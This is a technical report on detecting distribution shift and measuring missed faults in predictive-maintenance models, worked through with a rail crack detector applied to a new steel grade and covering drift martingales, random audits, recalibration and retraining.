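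A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that each new p-value will be low. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over all values of p, the multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the gambler's money is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In a fair game without debt, the chance of ever reaching c units from a start of one is at most 1/c. An operator who sets the warning at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever receiving a false warning, however long the monitoring runs and however often staff check it.

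This protection slows detection. With the bet above, the money takes at least 12 consecutive readings with p = 0.02 to reach 100 units. A riskier bet, which multiplies the money by 0.15 × p^(−0.85), would take only four, but one ordinary reading with p = 0.5 would reduce the money by 73%.

A long quiet period before a change delays the warning even longer. The game is fair on average only because of rare lucky runs, so a gambler who bets the same way every time usually loses. With the 1.5 − p bet, 1,000 ordinary readings typically reduce one unit to about 10⁻²⁰. After a real change, it would take about 115 readings with p = 0.02 to get back to one unit. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that in some cases the delay grows in proportion to how long the stream ran before the change, so a railway that has monitored a stable fleet for years would get the slowest warnings.

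Their solution is to start a new bet at every reading. The stakes add up to no more than one unit, so the limit on false warnings still holds, but each bet includes only the evidence since it began. In simulations of a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay for the latest changes was about 350 times shorter than with the original method. In theory, the delay after T unchanged readings is close to

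ln(T) / D

for large T, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new readings are from the old. For the steel example D is 1.5²/2 = 1.125, so after 1,000 old-steel readings the formula gives about six new ones, much like CUSUM but without advance knowledge of the scores. These results assume independent readings and a single abrupt change. Replacement rails that arrive a few at a time satisfy neither condition unless the operator monitors them as a separate stream.

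### Delays and false warnings in experiments

The most relevant tests with images come from two related projects at Stanford, which used the simulated taxiing aircraft described earlier. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, combined the old-versus-new classifier with a martingale. At each step, a network receives one old image and one new image in random order and predicts which is newer. A correct prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The team then retrains the network with the latest image. Hindy and colleagues ran several of these monitors at once, on the system's inputs and outputs, to identify the cause of a shift as well as detect it. Both teams compared their method with an older conformal martingale, which in most of the tests measured how far each image was from its nearest neighbour.

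| Change | Mean steps to a warning, old-versus-new classifier | Mean steps to a warning, older martingale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daylight fades into evening | 14 | 161 |
| Noise added to the camera images | 15 | 38 |
| New airport | 22 | 63 |

Each row covers 100 trials. The older method missed the evening shift in 34 of them, while the classifier missed none. With a limit of 100, the fastest possible warning comes after 13 correct guesses in a row, so an average of 14 is almost as fast as that limit allows. In 300 further trials without a shift, Luo and colleagues recorded two false warnings, or 0.7%, within the promised 1%.

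They also tested a floating robot that used a camera to dock with a printed target. After each docking, they stuck another white strip over the target to imitate chipped paint. The classifier gave its warning at the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed at the 30th. The older method gave no warning before the failure. The result is encouraging but comes from a single run.

A step in these experiments is one image from one complete run, because images from the same run are too similar to count as separate evidence. If a railway's inspection train passes once a week and captures only one independent image of the new steel each time, thirteen steps take three months. One week could be enough if the new steel is already in service at thirteen separate sites.

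Prinster and colleagues measured delays for a harder kind of change, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes shifts. On datasets of medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 readings respectively to give a warning. An established method that tracks the error rate directly took 537 to 803, with the same 1% limit on false warnings. But both methods received the true outcome after every reading, which on a railway would mean sending an inspector to more than a hundred segments. The comparison therefore shows how efficiently each method uses confirmed labels and does not test detection without them.

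### Checking a single reading

Novelty detection checks whether a single input is unlike the training data. It is meant to help a maintenance team decide whether to trust the model's prediction for a particular rail segment, which a warning about a whole batch cannot do. If the input is unlike the training data or the model's confidence is low, the system can abstain, meaning it gives no prediction and refers the segment to a person or another inspection method.

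The easiest check uses the classifier's confidence. If engineers trained the crack model on equal numbers of healthy and cracked old-steel segments, it estimates the odds of a crack at score s as e^(3s − 4.5). The railway might let the model decide only when the estimated probability of a crack is below 10% or above 90%, so that it abstains at scores from 0.77 to 2.23.

| | Old steel | New steel |
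|---|---:|---:|
| Cracked segments passed as healthy | 1% | 23% |
| Cracked segments sent to a person | 21% | 54% |
| Cracked segments flagged by the model | 78% | 23% |
| Healthy segments sent to a person | 21% | 1% |

With abstention, the model misses 23% of the cracks in the new steel, whereas a single threshold would miss half. However, the share of segments sent to a person drops from 21% to less than 2%, because most new-steel segments are healthy and now score far below the uncertain range. An engineer might expect the share to rise, since an unfamiliar material ought to make a model less certain. Someone monitoring the number of abstentions would correctly conclude that the model had become more certain, but the extra certainty is unjustified.

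A typical cracked new-steel segment that passes the confidence check has a score of 0.5. The model gives it a 4.7% probability of being cracked, but the correct probability at that score is 82% when healthy and cracked new-steel segments are equally common. The check fails because the model calculates its confidence from data on the old steel.

A distance-based check measures how far a reading is from anything in the training data, regardless of the model's verdict. At 0.5, this segment is half a standard deviation from the average healthy old-steel segment, and 62% of healthy old-steel segments are further from that average. Any distance limit strict enough to reject this segment would therefore also reject most healthy track.

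The distance check can even mislead. Suppose it rejects scores more than 2.33 standard deviations below the healthy old-steel average or more than 2.33 above the cracked old-steel average. It would reject about 20% of healthy new-steel segments, compared with 1% of healthy old-steel ones, but only about one in 8,000 cracked new-steel segments. The jump from 1% to 20% shows that the new steel is different, but it doesn't help identify which rails are cracked, and crews sent to the rejected segments would almost always find nothing wrong.

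Another sensor can help if it responds to the steel itself. For instance, an eddy-current coil might give a baseline reading four standard deviations higher on the new steel, cracked or not, because the steel's magnetic properties differ. A limit that flags 1% of old-steel segments would then flag about 95% of new-steel ones, including the cracked segment that scored 0.5. A second camera that produced much the same crack score would add little. A deep network's internal features may also reflect the steel grade, but the network is trained to separate cracked from healthy rail and may have discarded whatever distinguishes one grade from another.

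Checking the recorded rail material is simpler still. If the asset register lists the grade of every rail, the software can abstain on any grade absent from the training data, whatever the score. This catches every new-steel segment with a correct entry, but all of those segments then have to be inspected by other means until engineers have validated the model. The check fails if the register is wrong or out of date, which is more likely where a short rail was put in during an overnight repair. Sensors and registers are wrong in different ways, so any disagreement between them is worth checking.

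Hodge and colleagues place such checks in a wider framework based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an operator claims that a system is safe. A Chinese road sign is outside the domain of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign despite having adequate images of it. Novelty detection may detect the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it is unlikely to detect the badly learned sign, because that input resembles the training data. Exposing that error requires testing with labelled examples.

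### Whether a change in the inputs matters

Engineers disagree about how much attention a warning based only on inputs deserves. Luo and colleagues argue that operators should act on every one, because their method so rarely raises a false warning. They add that waiting for performance to drop can be dangerous. They give the example of a bolt that slowly works loose but does its job until it falls out, so a record of its performance shows nothing wrong until it is too late. Other parts of a well-designed system may also hide a component's errors by compensating for them, until several components drift at once.

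This argument defines a false warning too narrowly. The 1% limit covers only warnings raised when nothing has changed, but conditions on a working railway are always changing. Winter arrives, a crew cleans the lens, or a contractor paints the rails white. A warning about one of these changes is statistically correct but may not be useful.

Prinster and colleagues demonstrated this on the medical spending data by changing the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 readings. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, and the unadjusted intervals contained it more often than before the change. A standard conformal martingale gave a warning anyway.

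WATCH, their own method, reduces such warnings by reweighting the reference data. If young patients become more common, the young patients in the reference data are given more weight, so a change in the mix alone no longer makes new readings look unusual. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If it rises and the main one does not, the shift is probably harmless. If both rise, the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct, and if only the main one rises, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The main martingale needs true outcomes, however, so a railway without inspection results could run only the input-only one. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing condition to the theorem behind the method, and state that the correction does not affect their experiments.

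*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also criticises tests that react to harmless shifts, and proposes tracking how much different models disagree on the new data. This method needs no labels but depends on assumptions about the kind of change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that label-free methods can guarantee few false warnings only by assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate, and therefore adds a small number of true labels. That assumption fails in the steel example, where the model gives a probability of 4.7% and the correct value is 82%.

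A more serious objection is that some harmful changes hardly affect the inputs, so no adjustment of the limits will reveal them. The heavier trains described earlier make a crack more dangerous without changing any image of it. Crack detection itself can also fail this way. Suppose another new steel leaves the scores of healthy segments unchanged but lowers those of cracked segments by 1.5 standard deviations, so that the model misses half the cracks. If 1% of segments are cracked, the average score for that steel falls by only 0.015 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, detecting that fall would take about 35,000 readings, even with the readings grouped by material. The same formula gives only four readings if they all come from segments that inspectors have already confirmed as cracked, but crews inspecting at random would have to examine about 400 segments to find four cracked ones.

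## Measuring missed faults when few assets are inspected

To measure recall, a railway needs confirmed labels for the assets its model did not flag, as well as for those it did. Ordinary maintenance produces few labels for unflagged assets. A railway can get more by inspecting a random sample of these assets, or by comparing the model's results with those of an inspection method that does not depend on the model.

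### Why confirmed labels are scarce

When 1% of rail segments are cracked, 100 random inspections find one crack on average, so crews mostly inspect segments where the model has raised an alert, and nobody labels the rest. Labels that exist only because of an earlier decision are called selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease, relates them to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. Doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, so accuracy measured on those patients may be wrong for everyone else.

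Labels also arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) followed a simulated mental-health classifier that handled 300 cases a day. Its precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors that used no labels gave no reliable signal. When true outcomes were available immediately, a monitor that used them gave a warning soon after the decline began. A week's delay in the outcomes postponed the warning, and with delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, no warning came within the simulated period.

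Maintenance records may also disagree with other sources. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a rule that counts a fault as confirmed if two of three sources agree: the operator's log, the machine controller's fault codes and the maintenance record. Experts review the unresolved cases. The rule removes isolated mistakes, but the sources are not fully independent if one fault code prompted both the log entry and the repair.

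Even a complete record may not show when a fault began. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) notes that engineers usually label a machine unhealthy for a somewhat arbitrary period before it fails. If they choose 30 days but the fault began 60 days before the failure, a correct alert 45 days before the failure counts as a false alarm.

If a crew replaces a points motor after an alert, nobody learns whether it would have failed in service. *Advancing from Predictive Maintenance to Intelligent Maintenance with AI and IIoT* (2020) lists as an open research problem how to learn when maintenance is needed without letting equipment fail. Examining the old motor can confirm a fault, such as a worn gearbox, but cannot show how soon the fault would have stopped the motor. Crack detectors are easier to check because the crew can see or measure the crack before removing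 the rail.

### What inspecting the alerts can measure

In the rail-steel example, the model raises 63 alerts on 10,000 segments of new steel, and crews confirm 50 cracks, so precision is 79%. These 63 inspections are consistent with 0, 50 or 500 missed cracks, which would make recall 100%, 50% or 9%.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any filter that selects items for review. Labels from the selected items cannot put a useful limit on how much the filter missed, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Two railways could have identical readings and identical inspection results for every alert, yet differ in how many of their unflagged rails are cracked. Any estimate based only on those readings and results would be the same for both railways.

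Extra inspections that staff choose are a poor substitute for random ones. A track inspector might examine an unflagged rail because a driver reported a rough ride, so cracks will probably be more common among rails chosen this way than among unflagged rails in general. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the added difficulty when the person choosing the cases has information that the model lacks. An analyst cannot correct for the driver's report if nobody recorded it.

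### Random inspections and the rule of three

The direct remedy is to inspect unflagged segments at random. On the new steel, 50 of the 9,937 unflagged segments are cracked, or about 0.5%. If a share p of them are cracked, the chance that n random inspections find no cracks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, an audit needs about 595 inspections to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed crack. On the old steel, where the model misses only 7 cracks in 10,000 segments, the audit would need about 4,100 inspections.

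Suppose the 595 inspections find no faults. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula used earlier for held-out machines. For large n, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no faults in 300 inspections, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, and with none in 595 it is about 0.5%.

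A limit of 0.5% of 9,937 segments allows for about 50 missed cracks, as many as the alerts found, so the model could still be missing half the cracks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the filter missed at most 0.5% of all items, recall may be only 50%.

With 50 confirmed cracks, the railway must rule out having missed six or more to show that recall is at least 90%. This takes about 3,900 inspections, or 39% of the unflagged segments, even if every inspection finds a healthy rail. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid audit can do much better in general. To rule out m missed items among N unflagged ones, an audit must inspect on the order of N/m items, even if it chooses each one based on earlier results.

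Finding a serious problem is easier than measuring it. An audit of 595 segments finds three missed cracks on average. If it finds exactly three, the best estimate is 50 missed cracks in total and a recall of 50%, but the 95% interval for recall runs from about 25% to 83%. This result is enough evidence to stop relying on the model, but not enough to estimate its recall precisely.

These calculations assume that an inspector finds every crack. If inspectors find only 80% of them, the upper limit after 595 clean inspections rises from 0.5% to about 0.63%. The detection rate matters when choosing between a site visit and a cheaper desk review like the one in Derby, which will not reveal a crack that the camera failed to capture.

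### Sampling by material and by risk

A random sample of the whole network would contain few new rails. If new steel makes up 5% of the track, the railway would have to inspect about 11,000 unflagged segments to include 595 with new steel. It can avoid this by using the asset register to sample new steel directly. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives a similar example, in which collecting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of a population may mean screening about 25,000.

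Sampling by risk can reduce the number of inspections further. The model still ranks segments well on the new steel, so most missed cracks score not far below the alert threshold of 1.5. Of the 9,937 unflagged segments, 691 score between 0 and 1.5, and about 43 of those are cracked. Inspecting 47 of these 691 segments at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one crack.

The railway must also sample the lower band. It must then weight the results, because the two bands differ in size and in the share of segments that crews inspected. The weight is the number of unflagged segments that each inspection represents. The table shows a plausible audit of 600 segments.

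| Score | Unflagged segments | Inspected | Cracks found | Weight | Estimated missed cracks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 1.5 | 691 | 200 | 13 | 3.5 | 45 |
| Below 0 | 9,246 | 400 | 0 | 23.1 | 0 |
| Total | 9,937 | 600 | 13 | | 45 |

The estimated recall is 50 / (50 + 45), or 53%, close to the true 50%. An analyst who ignored the weights would apply the raw rate of 13 cracks in 600 inspections to all 9,937 segments and estimate 215 missed cracks.

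This audit gives strong evidence that recall is low. With 95% confidence, the upper band alone contains at least 27 missed cracks, so recall is at most about 65%. The audit gives much weaker evidence about the lower band, which could contain up to 69 cracks by the rule of three. Sampling by risk therefore reduces the number of inspections needed to show that a model is bad, but not the number needed to show that a good model misses nothing.

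A poor score does not bias the estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same method for finding harmful comments that a platform missed, and explains that a bad classifier only makes the groups less useful, because people still decide each label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds that the estimate is unbiased only if sampling is random within each group and the weights match the group sizes.

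Importance sampling gives each asset its own chance of inspection, which is higher where an error seems likely. The analyst then divides each result by that chance. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) treats it as more effective than sampling by group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two methods and tested them on six datasets. They measured efficiency as the error variance of simple random sampling divided by that of the combined method, so a value of 2 means the combined method needs half as many labels for the same precision.

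On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier had an error rate of about 1%, the combined method reached an efficiency of 9.0 with 100 labels. On breast-cancer data, the combination scored 1.65, while importance sampling alone scored 0.92, worse than random sampling. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone scored 3.4 and the combination 2.2. The gains depend on how accurate the guesses are about where errors are likely. In the steel example, a railway that sampled mainly where the model was least certain would do well. But on a steel that gave cracked rails very low scores, the same plan would send most inspections to the wrong places.

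### Accuracy estimates that need no labels

Because inspections are expensive, researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores. These methods estimate how a change in the data affects errors, whereas the input drift alarms described earlier only detect the change.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled data from the old conditions to find the confidence level below which the share of segments equals the model's error rate. The share of new segments below that level is then the estimated error rate under the new conditions. On the old steel, the crack model is wrong about 6.7% of the time. It is least confident near its alert threshold, and 6.7% of old-steel segments score within about 0.25 of that threshold. Only 0.4% of new-steel segments do, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 99.6%. This is close to the true figure of 99.4%, but it is useless for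 safety because accuracy has risen while recall has fallen to 50%.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), available in the NannyML library, can estimate recall. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas. CBPE estimates the number of faults found by adding up the predicted fault probabilities of all flagged assets, and the number missed by doing the same for all unflagged assets. This works well if the probabilities are correct, since 100 unflagged assets that each have a 2% chance of a fault contain two faults on average.

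The next table applies this to the new steel, with probabilities that are correct for old steel when 1% of segments are cracked.

| | CBPE estimate | True value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cracks flagged | 9.7 | 50 |
| Cracks missed | 0.7 | 50 |
| Recall | 93% | 50% |
| Precision | 15% | 79% |

The estimated recall is the same as on the old steel. The new steel lowers every score, and lower scores mean fewer cracks under the old probabilities. The method therefore estimates about 10 cracks instead of 100, so the model appears to have found nearly all of them.

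Both methods assume that P(y|x), the chance of a fault given the reading, has not changed. Leest and colleagues describe this as the common assumption of performance estimates made without labels. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so it violates this assumption by definition. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the problem circular because CBPE becomes less reliable in the conditions where monitoring matters most, and notes that CBPE then typically overestimates performance.

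Recent tests found large errors in estimates of recall and precision even under milder changes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusted confidence scores separately for each class, because a single adjustment tends to leave a model overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The method was tested on 197 changes in everyday images and photographs of skin lesions. Its estimates of accuracy were wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The errors were 15.8 points compared with 19.4 for recall, and 24.1 compared with 27.3 for precision.

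An average error of 16 percentage points is too large for deciding whether to rely on a crack detector, since the true figure could easily be 74% when the estimate is 90%. Li and colleagues designed their method for changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner, and state that no such estimate can be guaranteed to be accurate under arbitrary shift. For severe changes, they recommend checking a small labelled sample.

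Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on radar in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They trained eight detectors, each on recordings from one time, and applied them to recordings from 70 other times as the sea grew calmer or rougher. With two classes, target and background, ATC's estimates of the error rate were off by 27 percentage points on average, with different levels of true error weighted equally. The estimates were worst when a detector was failing badly.

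Their own method reduced the error to 2.2 points by assuming that targets were as common as in the training data. With two classes, it amounts to ranking the readings by score, labelling the top ones as targets in the same proportion as in training, and measuring how far the detector's probabilities differ from those labels. The assumption is reasonable for recordings made by one radar over less than three days. On a railway, the method would correctly flag the new steel, where the probabilities add up to 10 cracks and the old rate implies 100. But it would also flag the new steel if those rails really had only 10 cracks, and such a drop is what a railway hopes for when it replaces worn track.

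### Returning diagnoses to the model

*Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the Belgian train operator SNCB that collects confirmed labels from its workshops. When a technical fault delays a train by at least six minutes, software collects the event codes that the train's computers recorded around that time. A classifier then suggests which of 12 categories the cause belongs to, such as doors, brakes or on-board signalling equipment. Technicians see the suggestion on a phone or tablet within seconds.

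The vehicle later goes to a workshop, where technicians examine it and record their own diagnosis. Their reports take days. If the diagnosis differs from the model's suggestion, a designated expert investigates whether the technician made a mistake or the model needs improving. The expert's decision becomes the confirmed label, which engineers can use to retrain the model.

The F1 score was typically about 80% on data from after the training period. On one fleet's training data, precision and recall were above 90% for common causes such as doors and couplings, but traction faults occurred only about once a year, too rarely for the model to learn them. A fleet of 300 vehicles has 50 to 100 incidents a month, so even a nationwide operator collects labels for rare faults slowly.

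SNCB's system records an incident when a train is late, whether or not the model would have predicted a fault. This avoids one form of selection and lets the team count the door or brake faults that the model misclassified among those incidents. But the system does not yet give predictive alerts, and it does not record faults that have not delayed a train.

Cases are also selected in another way, because experts investigate only those where the model and the technician disagree. Nobody notices when both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely if technicians read the model's suggestion first and look for evidence to support it. Tod and colleagues ask how technicians can keep confidence in the system without trusting it blindly, and acknowledge that labels from a large and varied workforce contain many biases. An operator could reduce the problem by hiding the suggestion in a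 random share of cases until the technician has recorded a diagnosis, and by having experts review a random sample of cases where the two agree.

### Second sensors and parallel running

A second sensor can provide labels for assets that the model did not flag. Suppose an ultrasonic inspection of the new steel leads crews to 60 confirmed cracks, and the camera model had flagged 30 of them. The camera model's estimated recall is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. This interval is much narrower than the one from 595 random inspections, and crews visit only the places where the second sensor found something.

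Estimating a camera model's recall from the cracks a second sensor finds is accurate only if the two miss cracks independently. Suppose half of 100 cracks are deep and half are shallow. The camera model finds 80% of the deep cracks and 20% of the shallow ones, so its true recall is 50%. The second sensor finds 90% of the deep cracks and 30% of the shallow ones, or 60 in total. If the two miss cracks independently within each group, the camera model will have flagged about 39 of those 60, and its recall will appear to be 65%. Calculating recall separately for deep and shallow cracks removes this error if crews measure depth. A new steel can also affect both sensors at once, so a small random audit is still useful.

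In parallel running, the railway runs the model alongside its existing inspections but does not use the model's output to decide where crews go. Inspectors keep to their usual schedule, and engineers later check whether the model had flagged each crack the inspectors found. This adds little cost, because the inspections would have taken place anyway. Inspectors should not see the model's alerts before recording their findings. The model's reading and the inspection should also be close together in time, because a crack that forms after the reading but before the inspection would wrongly count as a miss.

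Engineers should fix the model version, alert threshold and method of analysis before they look at the results, as in a test on held-out machines. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees depend on this.

A parallel run has to continue until inspectors have found enough cracks to measure recall. By the formula used for held-out machines, showing that recall is above 95% takes 59 cracks, all of them flagged. If 1% of the new steel segments are cracked, finding that many means inspecting about 5,900 segments. In the steel's first years, the rate may be closer to 0.1%, and the same number of inspections would find only about six cracks. Flagging all six would show only that recall is above 61%. Both results cover only the kinds of crack that inspectors can find.

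## Restoring performance: manual inspection, recalibration and retraining

An operator who learns that a model is missing faults can inspect the affected assets by hand, move the alert threshold or retrain the model. These responses differ mainly in the data they need. Manual inspection needs no new data, so it can start at once. Moving the threshold needs readings from a few dozen inspected assets, and retraining usually needs many more, including enough faulty ones to learn from. The operator can use the inspection results for both.

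### Inspecting the affected assets

The fallback is the inspection method a railway uses when it does not trust the model's output. Suppose 500 of a railway's 10,000 rail segments are made of the new steel, and 1% of those 500, or five, are cracked. The model would detect two or three of the five. Inspectors who detect 80% of cracks would find four, but they would have to make 500 visits. The model can still cover the other 9,500 segments if the asset register correctly shows which segments are made of the new steel.

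The railway should also base the interval between manual inspections on how fast cracks grow, and not count on repeated camera passes to catch what the first one missed. A camera train may pass every week, while a person on foot might come every few months, but the model's misses probably aren't independent from one pass to the next. A crack that gives a weak signal one week is likely to give a weak signal the next. Four passes at 50% recall would find 94% of the cracks if the misses were independent, so the actual share is probably lower.

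Falling back on manual inspection also requires enough examiners. Network Rail's examination team lost six examiners after the company adopted its clamp model. A railway that cuts staff as its models improve should work out how many assets it could still inspect by hand, and how quickly. Manual inspection is easiest to expand where routine inspections have continued alongside the model, because the crews and procedures already exist.

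### Moving the alert threshold

Recalibration changes how the railway interprets the model's scores without changing the model. On the new steel, healthy segments score −1.5 on average and cracked ones 1.5, so moving the threshold from 1.5 to 0 restores the original recall of 93.3% and false-alarm rate of 6.7%. The new threshold should apply only to the new steel, because it would flag half of the healthy segments on the old rails.

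Engineers can estimate the new healthy average from fairly few readings. With 25 healthy segments from different sites, the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2. If the estimate is two standard errors too high, the threshold is too high by the same amount, and recall is 86%. With 100 segments, an estimate two standard errors too high gives a recall of 90%.

This works only if the gap between healthy and cracked segments is still 3. Suppose the new steel also halves the crack signal, so that cracked segments average 0.

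| Gap between averages | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Cracks missed per 100 | False alarms per 9,900 healthy segments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 7 | 661 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 6.7% | 50 | 661 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 23 | 2,244 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 93.3% | 50% | 7 | 4,950 |

With the smaller gap, the threshold that makes the two error rates equal is −0.75. It misses almost a quarter of the cracks and flags almost a quarter of the healthy rails. A lower threshold can restore recall, but only by flagging half the healthy track. The railway needs a better sensor or a second one. If two sensors have independent noise, and their healthy and cracked averages are d₁ and d₂ standard deviations apart, the best combination of their readings has a separation of

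√(d₁² + d₂²)

The existing sensor now provides 1.5, so the second sensor would need to provide about 2.6 to bring the total back to 3. Averaging four passes of the existing sensor would also give 3 if the noise were independent between passes, but dirt or surface wear may affect every pass in the same way.

Engineers need confirmed cracks to find out whether the gap has shrunk. Four are enough for a rough check, because their average has a standard error of 0.5 and the two possibilities in the table differ by 1.5. These cracks should come from the fallback inspections or random audits, because cracks found through the model's alerts would make the gap look too large. With the weakened signal, only 7% of cracked segments score above the old threshold of 1.5, and their scores average 1.94. An engineer who used them would estimate the gap at 3.4 and conclude that the signal had not weakened.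 The midpoint threshold would then be about 0.2, with a true recall of 41%.

### Retraining with old and new examples

Retraining adjusts the model's internal weights, so the model can learn a new kind of signal as well as a new threshold. A common approach is to retrain on all the old and new data. Hurtado and colleagues warn that this becomes impractical as data accumulate, and that companies do not always keep their old data, sometimes for legal reasons. When new data are scarce, several studies they review found it better to start from an existing model than from random weights.

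A few new examples have little influence on an average loss. If the training set has 1,000 cracks in old steel and 10 in new steel, the new ones make up about 1% of the cracks, so the model can fit them poorly and still have a low average loss. Engineers can give each new example more weight, but this adds no information about cracks in new steel, and a flexible network may memorise the ten examples.

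Importance weighting uses the same idea when the new conditions are already present in the old data but rare. It multiplies each old example's loss by the ratio of its frequency in operation to its frequency in training:

L(w) = (1/n) × Σ [Q(xᵢ) / P(xᵢ)] × ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training pictures show wet track, but half of the pictures in service will. Each wet picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted average is less precise because the 100 wet pictures now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σ weights)² / Σ weights², falls from 1,000 pictures to 360.

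If no training picture shows wet track, there is nothing to reweight. The same is true for the new steel if the steel grade is a model input, because no old example has that grade. If the grade is not an input, the failure is harder to notice. The software can calculate weights because the old data contain scores in the right range, but the labels for those scores are wrong for the new steel, so giving more weight to old segments with those scores reinforces the wrong answer.

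### Adapting to unlabelled readings

Senoner, Kratzwald and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management*, note that retraining and fine-tuning both require labels from the new setting. They instead used adversarial domain adaptation, which needs labelled old data but only unlabelled new data. One neural network converts each reading into internal features and makes a prediction from them. A second network measures how far the features of old and new readings differ. Training adjusts the first network to keep both its prediction errors and this difference small. The method follows from the Ben-David bound, an upper limit on the error on new data that falls as the difference between old and new data shrinks.

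The method was tested on records from Aker Solutions, a Norwegian engineering company that makes pipe sections for oil platforms. It predicted production times for one project using labelled data from a very different one, and it outperformed the alternatives tested. This is evidence that the method can work on real industrial data. However, the result may not carry over to detecting rare faults, because every pipe section has a production time, whereas a railway may have one crack in a hundred segments.

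That difference in frequency can cause the method to adjust scores incorrectly. Suppose engineers trained the crack model on equal numbers of healthy and cracked old segments, whose scores average 1.5. The unlabelled new segments, of which 1% are cracked, average −1.47. An algorithm that matches the two averages adds 2.97 to every new score, when the correct adjustment is 1.5. Healthy new segments then average 1.47, and nearly half of them trigger alerts. Adversarial methods match whole distributions, but they can produce the same error. Engineers can avoid it here by comparing the new readings with old ones in which 1% of segments are cracked, if that is also the rate on the new steel.

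Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*. They argue that telling similar faults apart may require features tied to a particular speed or load, so a method that removes every difference between operating conditions may discard useful information.

### Models pretrained on many machines

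Zou and colleagues' own approach belongs to a recent group of foundation models for sensor data. These are large models trained on broad data, which users can adapt to a specific task with few examples. *UniFault* (2025) describes one trained on more than nine billion data points, mostly from bearings, and reports strong results after fine-tuning on a few labelled examples. *ECHO* (2025) presents another, trained on a large collection of audio, and claims the best results on several tests of machine sound and vibration. *FISHER* (2025) introduces a third, but notes that researchers had hardly discussed whether such models generalise to completely unseen tasks.

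Zou and colleagues tested their model on ten public bearing datasets. Its accuracy was 99.40% when training covered all ten. Without adaptation, it stayed above 80% for most unseen operating conditions between those in the training data. On one dataset from a machine absent from training, accuracy was 20.26%, about the same as guessing among five equally common classes. Fine-tuning on five labelled samples per class from that machine raised accuracy to 95.63%.

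Pretraining therefore did not give this model a usable diagnosis for that machine, but it may have greatly reduced the number of labels needed. The size of the reduction depends on where the five samples came from. If they were short extracts from the same bearings as the test recordings, the model could have learned to recognise the individual bearings, as in the CWRU tests. *FreqCondNorm* (2026), which proposes another pretrained model, avoids this by keeping each bearing run entirely in either the training set or the test set.

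Five samples per class may also take a long time to collect. If 1% of segments are cracked, finding five cracks takes about 500 random inspections. The Belgian operator SNCB saw traction faults only about once a year in one fleet, so collecting five examples might take five years.

Physics-based features, such as the calculated fault frequencies described earlier, offer some of the same benefit without pretraining. In tests by Vieira and colleagues, these features did better than a neural network on two of the three sets of unseen bearings. That network had no pretraining, so the result does not show how a foundation model would compare.

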